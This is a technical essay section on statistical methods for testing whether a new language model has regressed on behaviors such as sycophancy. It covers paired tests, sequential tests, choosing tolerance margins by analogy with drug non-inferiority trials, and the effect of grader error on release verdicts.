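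The interval δ̂ ± 1.96 × SE assumes that sampling error follows a normal curve, which is a good approximation when there are many discordant prompts but a poor one in small tests. If two models agree on all of 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an upper limit of zero, so the new model passes at any margin. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such methods usually produce error bars that are far too small on small benchmarks, and they advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

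A score interval avoids this failure. Instead of computing one standard error from the observed counts, the analyst takes each possible value θ of the difference, works out what the standard error would be if θ were true, and keeps the values that the data do not reject. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a score test by Nam as the standard for paired non-inferiority studies, and Tango's interval as its counterpart. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* writes Tango's statistic as

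T(θ) = (b − c − nθ) / √(n × [2q + θ(1 − θ)])

where q is the most likely rate of newly good responses if the difference is θ. The upper limit is the value of θ at which T equals −1.96. For 50 newly bad and 44 newly good responses it is 1.61 points, against 1.59 from the simple formula. For 100 prompts without a disagreement it is 3.7 points instead of zero. The score interval costs nothing extra to compute and is the better default.

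An exact test uses the probabilities of the possible counts directly, and it can guarantee that the false-pass rate stays below its limit. It is harder to construct for a margin than for a null hypothesis of no difference. If the models have equal rates, a discordant prompt is equally likely to be newly bad or newly good. If the new model is worse by exactly 2 points, the probability that a discordant prompt is newly bad depends on the share of all prompts that are discordant, which is unknown. That probability is two in three if the share is 6 percent and five in six if it is 3 percent. An exact test has to allow for the least favorable share.

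That guarantee usually reduces power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared tests of no difference in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal error rate of 5 percent, the usual exact test's actual error rate never exceeded 3.7 percent, so the test was more conservative than necessary. The normal approximation's error rate exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. An exact method is therefore worth using mainly when few prompts are discordant, as with very rare behaviors, or when the gate requires a strict guarantee.

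### Detecting degradation and ruling it out

The most developed paired test for language models is designed to detect regressions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact one-sided McNemar test to check whether making a model more efficient to run has reduced its accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the two versions are equally accurate. Under this hypothesis, each discordant question is like the toss of a fair coin, and the P value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses. For 60 newly bad responses among 104 discordant questions, the P value is 0.07, as given above.

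In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues stored Llama-3.1 8B Instruct's working memory of the text at lower precision. Across 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, 1,241 answers became wrong and 1,042 became right, a net loss of 0.79 points (P = 0.000017). Pairing the answers by question gave a standard error of 0.19 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have raised it to about 0.44, and the 95 percent interval for the loss would have included zero. In a typical case, with accuracy near 50 percent and 10 percent of answers changing between right and wrong, they calculate that pairing cuts the variance to a fifth.

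They also report that the test can detect a loss of 0.3 points. Their evidence comes from a 70-billion-parameter model in which, out of 20,282 answers, 453 became wrong and 395 became right. The P value from the pooled questions was 0.025, and a 95 percent interval for the loss runs from just above zero to 0.57 points. This is modest evidence, because they tested 17 variants and combined the benchmarks in three ways, one of which gave a P value of 0.076 for this variant. However, the standard errors alone imply that a paired test on tens of thousands of questions can detect differences of a few tenths of a point.

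Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a compressed model that the test narrowly fails to flag may still have lost some accuracy. Another compressed version of the 70B model lost 0.20 points with a pooled P value of 0.063, and none of the three tests flagged it. The 95 percent interval for its loss reaches 0.44 points, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points and fail one with a margin of 0.3. The version with the significant loss of 0.3 points would pass at a margin of 1 point.

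NVIDIA's tool turns the same test into verdicts. PASS means that there is no evidence of a meaningful regression, and INCONCLUSIVE means that there are too few data to detect one of the chosen size. The second verdict prevents a model from passing because it was hardly tested. But BLOCK requires a statistically significant regression whose estimated size exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, the model with 72 newly bad responses would get only a warning, because its estimated regression is 1.8 points, even though the interval reaches 3.1. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar likewise test the null hypothesis that a model's outputs have not changed at all.

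Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions on which the versions are unlikely to differ, since these add computation but no signal. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. In a non-inferiority test, however, the margin applies to the full population of prompts, so if half the prompts are removed, a margin of 2 points has to become 4 points on the rest. Removing questions can also hide regressions. When Kübler and colleagues compared the original with a 4-bit version, the reduced set missed 14 percent of the changed answers. A retrained model may differ from its predecessor far more than a compressed copy does, and it may start to fail on prompts that the old model always handled well.

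### Repeated responses and related prompts

Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning the same model on the same machine changed 1.3 percent of the scores, even with deliberate randomness switched off. A developer can reduce this noise by collecting K responses per prompt from each model, averaging them, and taking the difference between the two averages for each prompt. Miller gives the variance of that difference as

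ω² + (σ²_old + σ²_new) / K

where ω² measures how much the underlying difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and the two σ² terms measure the randomness of the responses. This sum takes the place of ψ − δ² in the sample-size formula.

Suppose two thirds of the variance in the praise example comes from random responses. With one response per prompt, the test needs 1,576 prompts. With four responses per prompt, it needs 788 prompts but 3,152 responses from each model. More repeats cannot reduce the requirement below about 525 prompts. Repeats are useful when good prompts are scarce. Otherwise, new prompts give more precision for the same number of responses.

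Like the turns of a conversation, the 3,152 responses are not independent observations, and the analyst must not count them as if they were. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that this mistake understates the standard error. Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness. A lower temperature changes the behavior under test, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that repeats cannot remove.

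Related prompts cause the same problem. Test sets often contain several paraphrases of one question, translations of one prompt or several turns of one conversation. Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks of this kind. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error by 10 percent on one, by 88 percent on another and threefold on the third. For paired data the corrected formula is

SE = √( Σ_groups [ Σ_prompts in group (dᵢ − δ̂) ]² ) / n

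where dᵢ is +1 for a newly bad response, −1 for a newly good one and 0 otherwise. The analyst adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. If the paraphrases of a question tend to go wrong together, their deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows.

Correcting for correlation between related prompts can change the test's result. For example, if the 1,576 prompts are four paraphrases each of 394 questions, and the differences within a question have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error rises by almost half. The upper limit then moves from 1.6 to 2.2 points, and the new model with 50 newly bad responses no longer passes. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends this kind of correction to paired non-inferiority tests on other measures, such as sensitivity. The method requires groups that are independent and limited in size, so a test using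 a handful of very long conversations would not qualify.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the principle to traits such as self-interest, using 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit, so each set of 180 prompts supplies only 30 independent observations. The paper also compares two samples of responses from the same model, which should show no difference. A developer can run this check on the old model before any release test. If the two samples differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the procedure or the standard error.

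### Looking at the data early

Responses arrive one at a time, so a developer may want to stop as soon as the result looks clear. Checking the ordinary interval repeatedly and stopping at the first pass raises the false-pass rate. If the true regression equals the margin, five equally spaced checks increase the rate from 2.5 percent to about 7 percent. One remedy is to plan the checks and use a stricter limit at each one. With five checks, an upper limit of δ̂ + 2.41 × SE keeps the overall rate at about 2.5 percent.

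Another kind of sequential test allows a check after every response and has no planned end. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money. Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network trained on the earlier batches sets a bet on how the two models' scores will differ, and the result multiplies the bettor's money. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy gains money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent. The test can therefore reject the null hypothesis if the money reaches 20 units.

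Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in stages and tested each stage for toxic output. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80 percent of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of runs that compared a model with itself. A tolerance ε lets the developer ignore small shifts. The null hypothesis is that the shift is within this tolerance, so the test limits false alarms rather than false passes and is not a non-inferiority test. A run without an alarm may only mean that the test has not run long enough. The tolerance applies to a distance between score distributions, which counts improvements as well as losses. In a translation experiment, the test flagged a replacement model that was much better than the original.

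Reversing the bet gives a sequential non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis is now δ ≥ Δ, and each randomly drawn prompt multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λ(Δ − dᵢ), where λ sets the size of the bet. With Δ at 2 points and λ at one third, a newly bad response multiplies the money by 0.67, a newly good one by 1.34 and an agreement by 1.007. The model passes if the money reaches 40 times its starting amount. This threshold keeps the false-pass rate at or below 2.5 percent, however often the developer checks the results.

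Allowing early stopping means that the sequential test needs stronger evidence than the fixed-size test at the planned sample size. With 50 newly bad and 44 newly good responses in 1,576 prompts, a model passes the fixed-size test, but the bettor ends with about 19 units, so the sequential test would have to continue unless the bettor had reached the required 40 units earlier. If the two models have equal rates and 6 percent of prompts are discordant, the sequential test takes roughly 1,200 prompts on average, fewer than the fixed-size test, but in one case out of ten it takes more than about 2,300. Bayesian rules also allow early stopping, but with a different kind of guarantee. A developer with a fixed budget of prompts and no urgency gains little from either method and can wait for the planned sample.

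## How large a regression should be tolerated?

The 2-point margin in the praise example was a placeholder. No formula for intervals or sample sizes can supply a better number, because Δ is a judgment about how much additional harm is acceptable. Drug regulators make a similar judgment using two margins instead of one.

### Two margins for a drug

A drug trial without a placebo group has to show that the new drug works at all and that it works well enough. FDA sets a margin for each. M1 is the whole effect over placebo that the established drug can reliably be assumed to have. If the new drug falls short of the established one by less than M1, it still has some benefit. M2 is the largest loss that is clinically acceptable. It cannot exceed M1 and is usually smaller, because patients with a serious disease should not lose most of the benefit they already have.

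The fixed-margin method produced the 1.05-point limit in the INJECT trial of the clot-dissolving drugs reteplase and streptokinase:

1. Analysts pooled all available placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. The drug lowered mortality by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval was 2.1 points. The lower figure became M1, to allow for sampling error in the old trials.
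2. A clinical decision followed that any new drug of this kind should lose no more than half of that benefit. Half of 2.1 gave an M2 of 1.05 points.
3. INJECT then ruled out an increase in mortality of that size.

If streptokinase saves at least 2.1 more patients in 100 than placebo, and reteplase loses fewer than 1.05 of those, then reteplase still saves over one more patient in 100 than placebo. This holds only if streptokinase worked as well in the new trial as in the old ones.

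The first step rests on data, but the second is a choice. A margin of 1.05 percentage points allows almost 105 additional deaths per 10,000 patients. FDA describes M2 as a matter of clinical judgment, but acknowledges that it is typically half of M1 at least partly because preserving more of the effect would make trials impractically large. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final guidance did not redefine M2, although drug companies had complained that the draft's definition was vague and subjective.

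FDA also enforces M1 more strictly than M2. A trial that fails to rule out a loss of M1 provides no assurance that the new drug works. FDA may accept a trial that narrowly misses M2, for example one that rules out a loss of 52 percent of M1 when the plan called for 50 percent.

### Anchors for a model without a placebo

M1 has no direct counterpart for a language model, but M2 corresponds to the largest acceptable regression. For safety comparisons, EMA wants the margin to be justified clinically, for example by an acceptable increase in risk. A developer can look in its own history for evidence of how large a regression is acceptable.

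A past version that the developer judged unacceptable can help set Δ. Suppose the developer once withdrew a version for flattery and kept a copy. On the 1,576 prompts from the praise example, the withdrawn version overpraises in 16 percent of its responses, 6.0 points more than the old model, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 7.6 points. As with M1, the cautious choice is the lower end of the interval. A regression of 4.5 points could then be as bad as the one that led to the withdrawal, so Δ has to be well below that. Unlike with the streptokinase trials, the developer can rerun this comparison on today's prompts.

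The withdrawn version is an example of a regression that was too large, but it does not establish what size would be acceptable. EMA advises drug developers to also look for trials in which experts concluded that a difference of a certain size was irrelevant. For language models, the counterpart would be an earlier update with a small measured regression that turned out not to matter. For sycophancy, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a regression did not matter, since the few users who tried the GPT-4o update before its launch seemed to like it.

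A developer can also base Δ on the gain from earlier mitigation. If a round of training cut overpraise from 14 to 10 percent, the developer could require every later model to keep at least half of that gain, which gives a Δ of 2 percentage points. This is the closest analogy to the fixed-margin method, with the model before mitigation in place of the placebo, and it has the same weakness. EMA objects that a fraction of a drug's effect is not in itself a clinical justification, because a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable. If the training had cut overpraise from 40 to 10 percent, the same rule would allow a regression of 15 points. A past gain can therefore support an upper limit on Δ, but the developer still needs a reason to think that a loss of that size is tolerable.

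### From percentage points to conversations

A more direct anchor is the number of additional people affected. If a model has N eligible conversations a day and the regression is δ, then

extra events per day = N × δ

At a million eligible conversations a day, each extra percentage point means 10,000 more events a day. The placeholder margin of 2 points would allow up to 20,000 a day, or 1.8 million over 90 days. If the developer decides it could defend at most 5,000 extra events a day, Δ is 5,000 divided by a million, or 0.5 points.

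N has to count the same units as the behavior rate. If the rate refers to conversations in which users share their own work, N is the number of those conversations rather than of all conversations. That number can be large even if the eligible share is small. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in fifty had one eligible conversation a week, a regression of one percentage point would add 100,000 events a week. The regression must also be measured on prompts weighted like real traffic.

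If a developer sets Δ by limiting the total number of extra events, the margin depends on the size of the service. With a limit of 1,000 extra events a day, a developer with a million eligible conversations a day gets a Δ of 0.1 percentage points, while one with 10,000 gets a Δ of 10 points, which allows a hundred times the additional risk per conversation. The larger developer can also argue that the benefits of its new model grow with traffic just as the harms do. A developer therefore needs a limit on the risk to each user as well as on the total number of events, and should use the smaller of the two resulting margins.

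### Severity before sample size

The tolerable number of extra events depends on what one event does to the person affected, how easily they can notice and undo it, and whether it harms anyone else. Ten thousand more endorsements of a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine could kill people, while the same number of extra compliments on mediocre poems would be a nuisance. The FDA applies the same principle when it asks for stricter margins where treatment failure is irreversible.

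The table below uses invented judgments to show how severity changes the margin and the number of shared prompts needed. The last column uses the sample-size formula for paired data, with 90 percent power when the two models have equal rates.

| Behavior | Tolerable extra events per million | Δ, in points | Discordant prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises work too highly | 20,000 | 2 | 6% | 1,580 |
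| Accepts a false factual claim | 5,000 | 0.5 | 6% | 25,200 |
| Endorses stopping prescribed medicine | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 10.5 million |

The number of prompts required grows with the inverse square of the margin, so developers are strongly tempted to choose a margin that suits the test set they have. A developer with 500 prompts could calculate that it needs a margin of about 3.6 points for 90 percent power and adopt that as Δ. If its service has a million eligible conversations a day, it would then be tolerating almost 36,000 extra events a day because its test set was small.

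The regulators differ on how far practicality may influence a margin. FDA allows the clinical judgment that sets M2 to depend partly on whether a large enough trial is practical. The EMA draft says that if a feasible trial cannot rule out a relevant difference, the sponsor should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate non-inferiority to the expected standard, rather than define an arbitrary margin that it can achieve. FDA's position has some merit in medicine, where a stricter margin could mean recruiting thousands more patients or running no trial at all. It is weaker for common model behaviors, since 25,000 prompts are far easier to obtain than 25,000 patients. For the medicine example in the table, an ordinary random sample is impractical even when testing a model. Evaluators should say so and look for another method rather than raise the margin a thousandfold.

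A regression can also do harm even if it is no larger than run-to-run noise. When Kübler and colleagues reran one model, 1.3 percent of the scores changed, but changes between identical runs go in both directions and largely cancel out. A regression of 1.3 points adds 13,000 events per million conversations for as long as the model is in use. Similarly, if a behavior rate drifts between 9 and 11 percent as the mix of users changes from week to week, users' tolerance of these temporary fluctuations does not show that they would accept a permanent move from 10 percent to 11.

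Noise limits which margins a given test can support. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the upper confidence limit on the regression is about 1.2 points when two models have identical measured rates, so the new model would fail a margin of 1 point unless it did better than the old one in the sample. If the developer can't run a larger test, it doesn't have a test that can support the claim it wants to make.

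### Points or proportions

An absolute margin limits the increase in percentage points, and a relative margin limits the ratio of the new rate to the old one. An increase of 2 points raises a 10 percent rate by a fifth but triples a 1 percent rate. The next table compares an absolute margin of 2 points with a relative margin of 1.2, which requires the new model's rate to be less than 1.2 times the old model's.

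| Old model's rate | Increase allowed by Δ = 2 points | Increase allowed by a ratio of 1.2 | Extra events per million at a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% more | 10 points | 100,000 |
| 10% | 20% more | 2 points | 20,000 |
| 1% | 200% more | 0.2 points | 2,000 |

Neither an absolute nor a relative margin is stricter in every case. A relative margin protects a low rate that took effort to achieve, but it allows a large regression in a model that already behaves badly. A developer can set both and require the new model to pass the stricter one, but this can take many more prompts. At a rate of 1 percent, if 0.6 percent of prompts are discordant, a margin of 0.2 points requires about 15,800 prompts, ten times as many as the original praise test.

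To test a relative margin on paired data, the analyst computes the ratio of the two counts and an upper limit on a logarithmic scale:

upper limit = (x_new / x_old) × exp(1.96 × √((b + c) / (x_old × x_new)))

Here x_old and x_new are the numbers of bad responses from the old and new models, and b + c is the number of discordant prompts. In the praise example, these are 158, 164 and 94. The ratio is 1.04 and its upper limit is 1.17, so the new model passes at a relative margin of 1.2.

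FDA uses ratios because they can be more stable when background rates change. Mortality in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials had been falling, so a constant proportional benefit would save fewer lives, and the old M1 of 2.1 points would overstate the benefit. For a later drug, tenecteplase, FDA therefore used relative risks. The comparator, alteplase, reduced mortality to at most 0.78 times the placebo rate, an M1 of 0.22. To keep half of that effect, tenecteplase mortality could be at most 0.89 times the placebo rate. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gave a margin of 1.14 for the mortality ratio of tenecteplase to alteplase. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104, and FDA approved the drug.

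An absolute margin allows a larger relative increase in bad outcomes when those outcomes are rarer than expected. Leening and Mahmoud (2021), in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, describe a heart valve trial whose investigators expected complications in 30.8 percent of patients on the standard valve and set a margin of 8.5 points, a relative increase of 28 percent. Only 9.6 percent had complications, so the same margin allowed a relative increase of 89 percent. Leening and Mahmoud reviewed 59 cardiology trials. Among those with absolute margins and overestimated event rates, the tolerated relative increase averaged 1.65 times the intended one.

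In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) rescaled the absolute margins of 48 comparisons in proportion to the event rate observed in the control group. The conclusion changed in 11 comparisons (22.9 percent). Ten treatments lost their non-inferior status and one gained it. None of the ten reports had mentioned the low event rate as a caution in its conclusions. The largest change was in CLASP IID, a trial of 180 patients, which had an expected event rate of 25 percent and a margin of 15 percentage points. The observed rate was only 4.8 percent, so the original margin would have tolerated about four times the observed rate. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 5.1 points, which was within the original margin but above the rescaled margin of 2.9 points.

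This does not mean that almost a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. The rescaling assumes that the investigators cared about the ratio, and it treats the observed control rate as exact, although in CLASP IID it came from three events among 63 patients. If a margin is a limit on the number of extra events, a lower starting rate is no reason to shrink it, because 2 points are still 20,000 events per million conversations. If the margin reflects a judgment that the behavior should not become more than a fifth more common, the developer should write it as a ratio from the start. Otherwise, a developer who expects a rate of 10 percent and sets Δ at 2 points will allow a 50 percent increase if the old model's rate turns out to be 4 percent.

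### How well has medicine justified its margins?

Reports of medical trials often fail to justify their margins. *Non-inferiority trials: inferior?* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 168 non-inferiority trials published in leading medical journals between 2010 and 2015. Of the reports, 98 percent stated the margin, but only 46 percent gave any justification for it. The share with an adequate justification is probably lower, because the reviewers counted any attempt. *Non-inferiority Clinical Trials* (Sidi, Stockton and Harel, 2024) cites five reviews in which between 23 and 45.7 percent of trials mentioned a justification.

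Of the trials that Rehal and colleagues sampled, 79 percent reported non-inferiority. This does not by itself show that the margins were too generous, because about 80 percent would have passed if every new treatment had been exactly as good as the old one and every trial had had 80 percent power. But a reader who does not know why a margin is acceptable cannot tell whether passing means anything for patients.

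Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree. Sidi and colleagues propose surveying clinicians about the loss they would accept and including their disagreement in the test. Adapted to a model, the rule uses the average margin named by K people, and the standard error becomes

√(SE² + s² / K)

where s is the standard deviation of their answers. Suppose that nine people name margins for overpraise that average 2 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the original example, the upper limit rises from 1.6 to 1.9 points, and the new model still passes, but narrowly.

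This prevents a developer from asking the most lenient colleague and treating the answer as fact. However, it defines the right margin as the average opinion. With enough respondents, the added uncertainty disappears, even if half of them would accept 4 points and the other half none. Whom the developer asks also matters. EMA recommends consulting patient representatives as well as experts. For a model, the equivalent would be people who use it for the purpose in question, including those a regression could hurt most. A survey is more useful if it describes the harm and how many people would be affected than if it asks for a margin in percentage points.

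### Setting the margin after the results

In the earlier example with 60 newly bad responses, the upper limit was 2.3 points. If the developer sees that limit and then sets the margin at 2.5 points, the model passes. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) shows that a margin placed just beyond the confidence interval always yields a pass. The test controls the false-pass rate only if the margin is chosen independently of the data. Writing the margin down before seeing the results is the simplest way to ensure this and to prove it to others.

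A margin chosen after a trial can still be independent of the data if it comes from a recognized standard. MannKind designed a trial to show that its inhaled insulin, Afrezza, was superior, and set no non-inferiority margin. The trial failed to show superiority. Campbell and Gustafson report that an FDA statistician then applied the standard margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of long-term blood sugar. The trial's upper limit for the difference was 0.3 points, and the FDA accepted the claim of non-inferiority. EMA's draft strongly discourages setting margins after the fact because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence them. Developers of language models have no established standard margins for flattery or tone, so it is safer for them to set margins in advance.

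Prespecifying a margin doesn't make it reasonable, though. Two trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran met their prespecified margin, which allowed the rate of strokes and related events to be up to 2 percentage points higher than with warfarin. An FDA advisory committee later judged the margin too generous. Because of this and concerns about liver toxicity, it concluded that the drug's benefit did not outweigh its risk, and FDA refused approval. In the six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin that FDA lists, patients on warfarin had between 0.6 and 4.1 such events per 100 patient-years. Adding 2 events would increase the highest of those rates by about half and more than quadruple the lowest.

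If a developer always tightens the margin after the test to the smallest one the model passed, the margin it announces is just the upper limit of the interval. The tighter margin makes the claim stronger, but Campbell and Gustafson relay the objection that a second test of the same size would confirm such a claim only about half the time. If the developer publishes the interval along with the verdict for the planned margin, readers can apply their own tolerance.

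Language model developers should set the margin before anyone has measured the behavior in the candidate. They test intermediate versions during training, so they may already know that flattery has risen by about 1 point. They could then choose a 2-point margin to suit the candidate and still truthfully say that they fixed it before the final test. They have less room to do this if they record a dated margin for each behavior, with the reason for it, before training starts.

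### Can other benefits buy a wider margin?

The purpose of non-inferiority testing supports allowing such trades. Rehal and colleagues consider the design appropriate only if the new treatment has another advantage, such as lower cost or fewer side effects. FDA also permits a wider M2 when the new drug is better tolerated or has another advantage that justifies it. A model that makes far fewer coding errors could likewise be worth a slight rise in excessive praise. A developer that refuses every such trade may withhold improvements that most users would choose.

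EMA accepts that a benefit can compensate for a modest loss in the overall assessment, but only once the trial has demonstrated the benefit. Its draft does not allow an assumed benefit to justify a larger margin at the planning stage. Leening and Mahmoud illustrate the risk of relying on an assumed benefit with bioresorbable scaffolds for narrowed arteries. These were meant to reduce late clots and the time patients needed anticlotting medicine, compared with conventional stents. On that expectation, several trials tested the scaffolds for non-inferiority, and the scaffolds passed on early clotting complications. Longer follow-up found that patients had more late clots and needed the medicine for longer than with stents, and the manufacturer stopped selling the scaffolds.

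Even a real benefit may be too small to justify the loss that a margin allows. Leening and Mahmoud compare two trials of faster procedures for patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. In one, the margin allowed a 71 percent increase in missed heart attacks for a procedure that saved 3.3 hours, while in the other it allowed almost a threefold increase to save one hour. Of the 59 trials in their review, 41 had an identifiable benefit of this kind, but only a minority of those 41 explained how the size of the margin related to the benefit.

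Another problem is that the benefits and harms may fall on different people. Better code for a programmer does not compensate someone whose delusion the model has encouraged. Trades are easier to defend when the same users receive both the benefits and the harms, the harms are mild and reversible, and users can see what they are giving up.

Leening and Mahmoud recommend testing the benefit for superiority and the loss for non-inferiority. A developer could adopt this as a two-tier rule. For example, it could release the new model if the upper limit for the increase in overpraise is below 2 points, or if that limit is below 3 points and the lower limit for the improvement in coding is above 5 points. The developer has to specify the benefit and its required size in advance, because among dozens of capability tests at least one will usually show a gain. The second route also adds a chance of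 error. If overpraise has truly risen by 2 points and coding has improved by no more than 5, the chance of release can rise above 2.5 percent, to at most 5 percent when each test has a 2.5 percent error rate. Stricter limits on both routes would reduce this chance.

A rule of this kind sets only how much one behavior may worsen for a given improvement in another. Weighing every gain and loss would require an explicit loss function, the basis of a Bayesian decision rule. A trade that is acceptable once also may not be acceptable at the next update, when the developer measures the regression from a model that has already used up part of the tolerance.

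## What do grading errors do to the verdict?

A tolerance margin sets the largest acceptable true regression, but the test compares only the rates at which a grader flags responses. The grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

### Equal errors make a regression look smaller

If a model's true behavior rate is r, the grader flags this share of its responses:

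flagged rate = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

The first term counts the cases it catches and the second its false alarms. Collecting the terms in r gives

flagged rate = J × r + (1 − Sp)

where J is Youden's J, or Se + Sp − 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the last term cancels when the analyst subtracts one flagged rate from the other:

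observed difference = J × δ

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same relation for the accuracy of two models. A grader that is imperfect but better than chance has a J between 0 and 1, so it makes a regression look smaller than it is.

Suppose the grader for excessive praise has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, so J is 0.75. The old model overpraises in 10 percent of its responses and the new one in 12 percent, so the regression is exactly at the 2-point margin. The grader flags 12.5 percent of the old model's responses and 14 percent of the new model's, so the observed difference is 1.5 points. With 4,730 unpaired responses per model, the new model passes about 11 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent.

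Collecting more responses raises the false-pass rate, because the confidence interval narrows around 1.5 points, which is below the margin. The rate is about 31 percent with 20,000 responses per model and 91 percent with 100,000.

The test's 2.5 percent false-pass rate now applies to a true regression of Δ/J, or 2.7 points, rather than Δ. If the developer knows J and trusts that the errors are equal, it can compare the upper limit with J × Δ, here 1.5 points, instead of Δ. That comparison needs about 10,200 responses per model, instead of 4,730, for 90 percent power when the models are equally good.

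The developer can't infer J from how often the grader agrees with people. If the behavior rate is 10 percent, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 90 percent of the time but has a J of zero.

### Errors do not always help the new model pass

Sloppy grading does not always favor a verdict of non-inferiority. Kim and Goldberg (2001), in *The effects of outcome misclassification and measurement error*, studied trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent. They found that errors unrelated to treatment can favor equivalence or work against it, depending on the type of outcome, how the trial defines equivalence, the size of the error rates and the true effect.

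The table below separates the two kinds of error in the praise example, with 4,730 unpaired responses per model. The false-pass rates are for models with true rates of 10 and 12 percent, and the power is for two models that both have a true rate of 10 percent.

| Grader | Observed difference | False-pass rate, Δ = 2 points | Power, Δ = 2 points | False-pass rate, ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
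| Perfect | 2.0 points | 2.5% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Misses 20% of cases | 1.6 points | 10% | 95% | 2.5% |
| Flags 5% of non-cases | 1.9 points | 3.4% | 79% | 23% |
| Makes both errors | 1.5 points | 11% | 84% | 26% |

Cases the grader misses lower both flagged rates, which reduces the difference between them and the sampling error. With an absolute margin, good and bad models therefore both pass more often. False alarms hardly shrink the difference but increase the sampling error, so they mainly make good models fail more often.

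With a relative margin, false alarms are the dangerous error, because they add nearly the same amount to both rates and pull the ratio toward 1. Missed cases leave the ratio unchanged, since they multiply both rates by the same factor.

Grint, White and colleagues (2026), in *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, simulated vaccine trials that count infections with an imperfect test. The new vaccine truly allowed 25 percent more infections than the old one, exactly the relative margin. When the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 95 percent, the new vaccine wrongly passed as non-inferior in 28 to 97 percent of trials, depending on how common infection was. When only sensitivity was imperfect, the false-pass rate stayed near 2.5 percent and power fell slightly. Grint and colleagues advise against non-inferiority trials that use tuberculosis infection as the outcome until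 a more specific test exists.

Shrinkage also makes superiority harder to show. A new model that cuts overpraise from 10 to 8 percent appears to cut it by only 1.5 points.

Grading errors are especially harmful in a paired test. If the grader errs independently on the two responses to a prompt, many prompts on which the models behave alike will look discordant. In the praise example, 6 percent of prompts are truly discordant, but about 15 percent appear discordant after grading. With 1,576 shared prompts, the false-pass rate rises to about 7 percent and power falls from 90 to 53 percent. A test against the corrected margin of 1.5 points would need about 7,060 prompts, because grading noise adds back much of the scatter that pairing had removed.

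### When the grader errs differently on the two models

Equal errors are a strong assumption for a release test, since a new model often writes in a new style. If the errors differ, the observed difference has two further terms:

observed difference = J_old × δ + r_new × (Se_new − Se_old) − (1 − r_new) × (Sp_new − Sp_old)

These terms can have either sign, and they do not vanish when δ is zero.

Suppose the new model's sycophancy is subtler, so that it no longer praises weak work lavishly but still tells users the work is ready to submit. The grader, developed on the old model's responses, catches 80 percent of the old model's sycophantic responses and only 60 percent of the new model's. Its specificity is 95 percent for both. If the true sycophancy rates are 10 percent for the old model and 12 percent for the new one, the grader flags 12.5 percent of the old model's responses and 11.6 percent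 of the new model's. A regression equal to the 2-point margin therefore looks like an improvement of 0.9 points, and with 4,730 responses per model, the new model passes about 99 percent of the time. Even if its true rate were 14 percent, a regression of twice the margin, it would pass about 75 percent of the time.

Grading errors can also block a model that is warmer but has not regressed. Suppose both models have a true rate of 10 percent and the grader's sensitivity is 80 percent on each, but it sometimes mistakes the new model's friendliness for flattery, so its specificity is 95 percent on the old model and 92 percent on the new one. The observed difference is then +2.7 points, and the gate almost always blocks the new model.

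In this second case, a 3-point change in specificity moved the result by 2.7 points. The same change in sensitivity would have moved it by 0.3 points. At a behavior rate of 10 percent, nine in ten responses are harmless, so small differences in how the grader treats harmless responses affect the result most.

A developer can also create unequal errors by accident, by comparing the new model's scores with old-model scores from an earlier version of the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured how much the set of items that a grader ranks in its top 30 percent changes when a newer version replaces it. For three families of open-weight graders, this change was 12 to 35 percentage points larger than the change between repeated runs of one version. The same version should therefore grade both models' responses, even if that means regrading the old ones.

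### Correcting the measured rates

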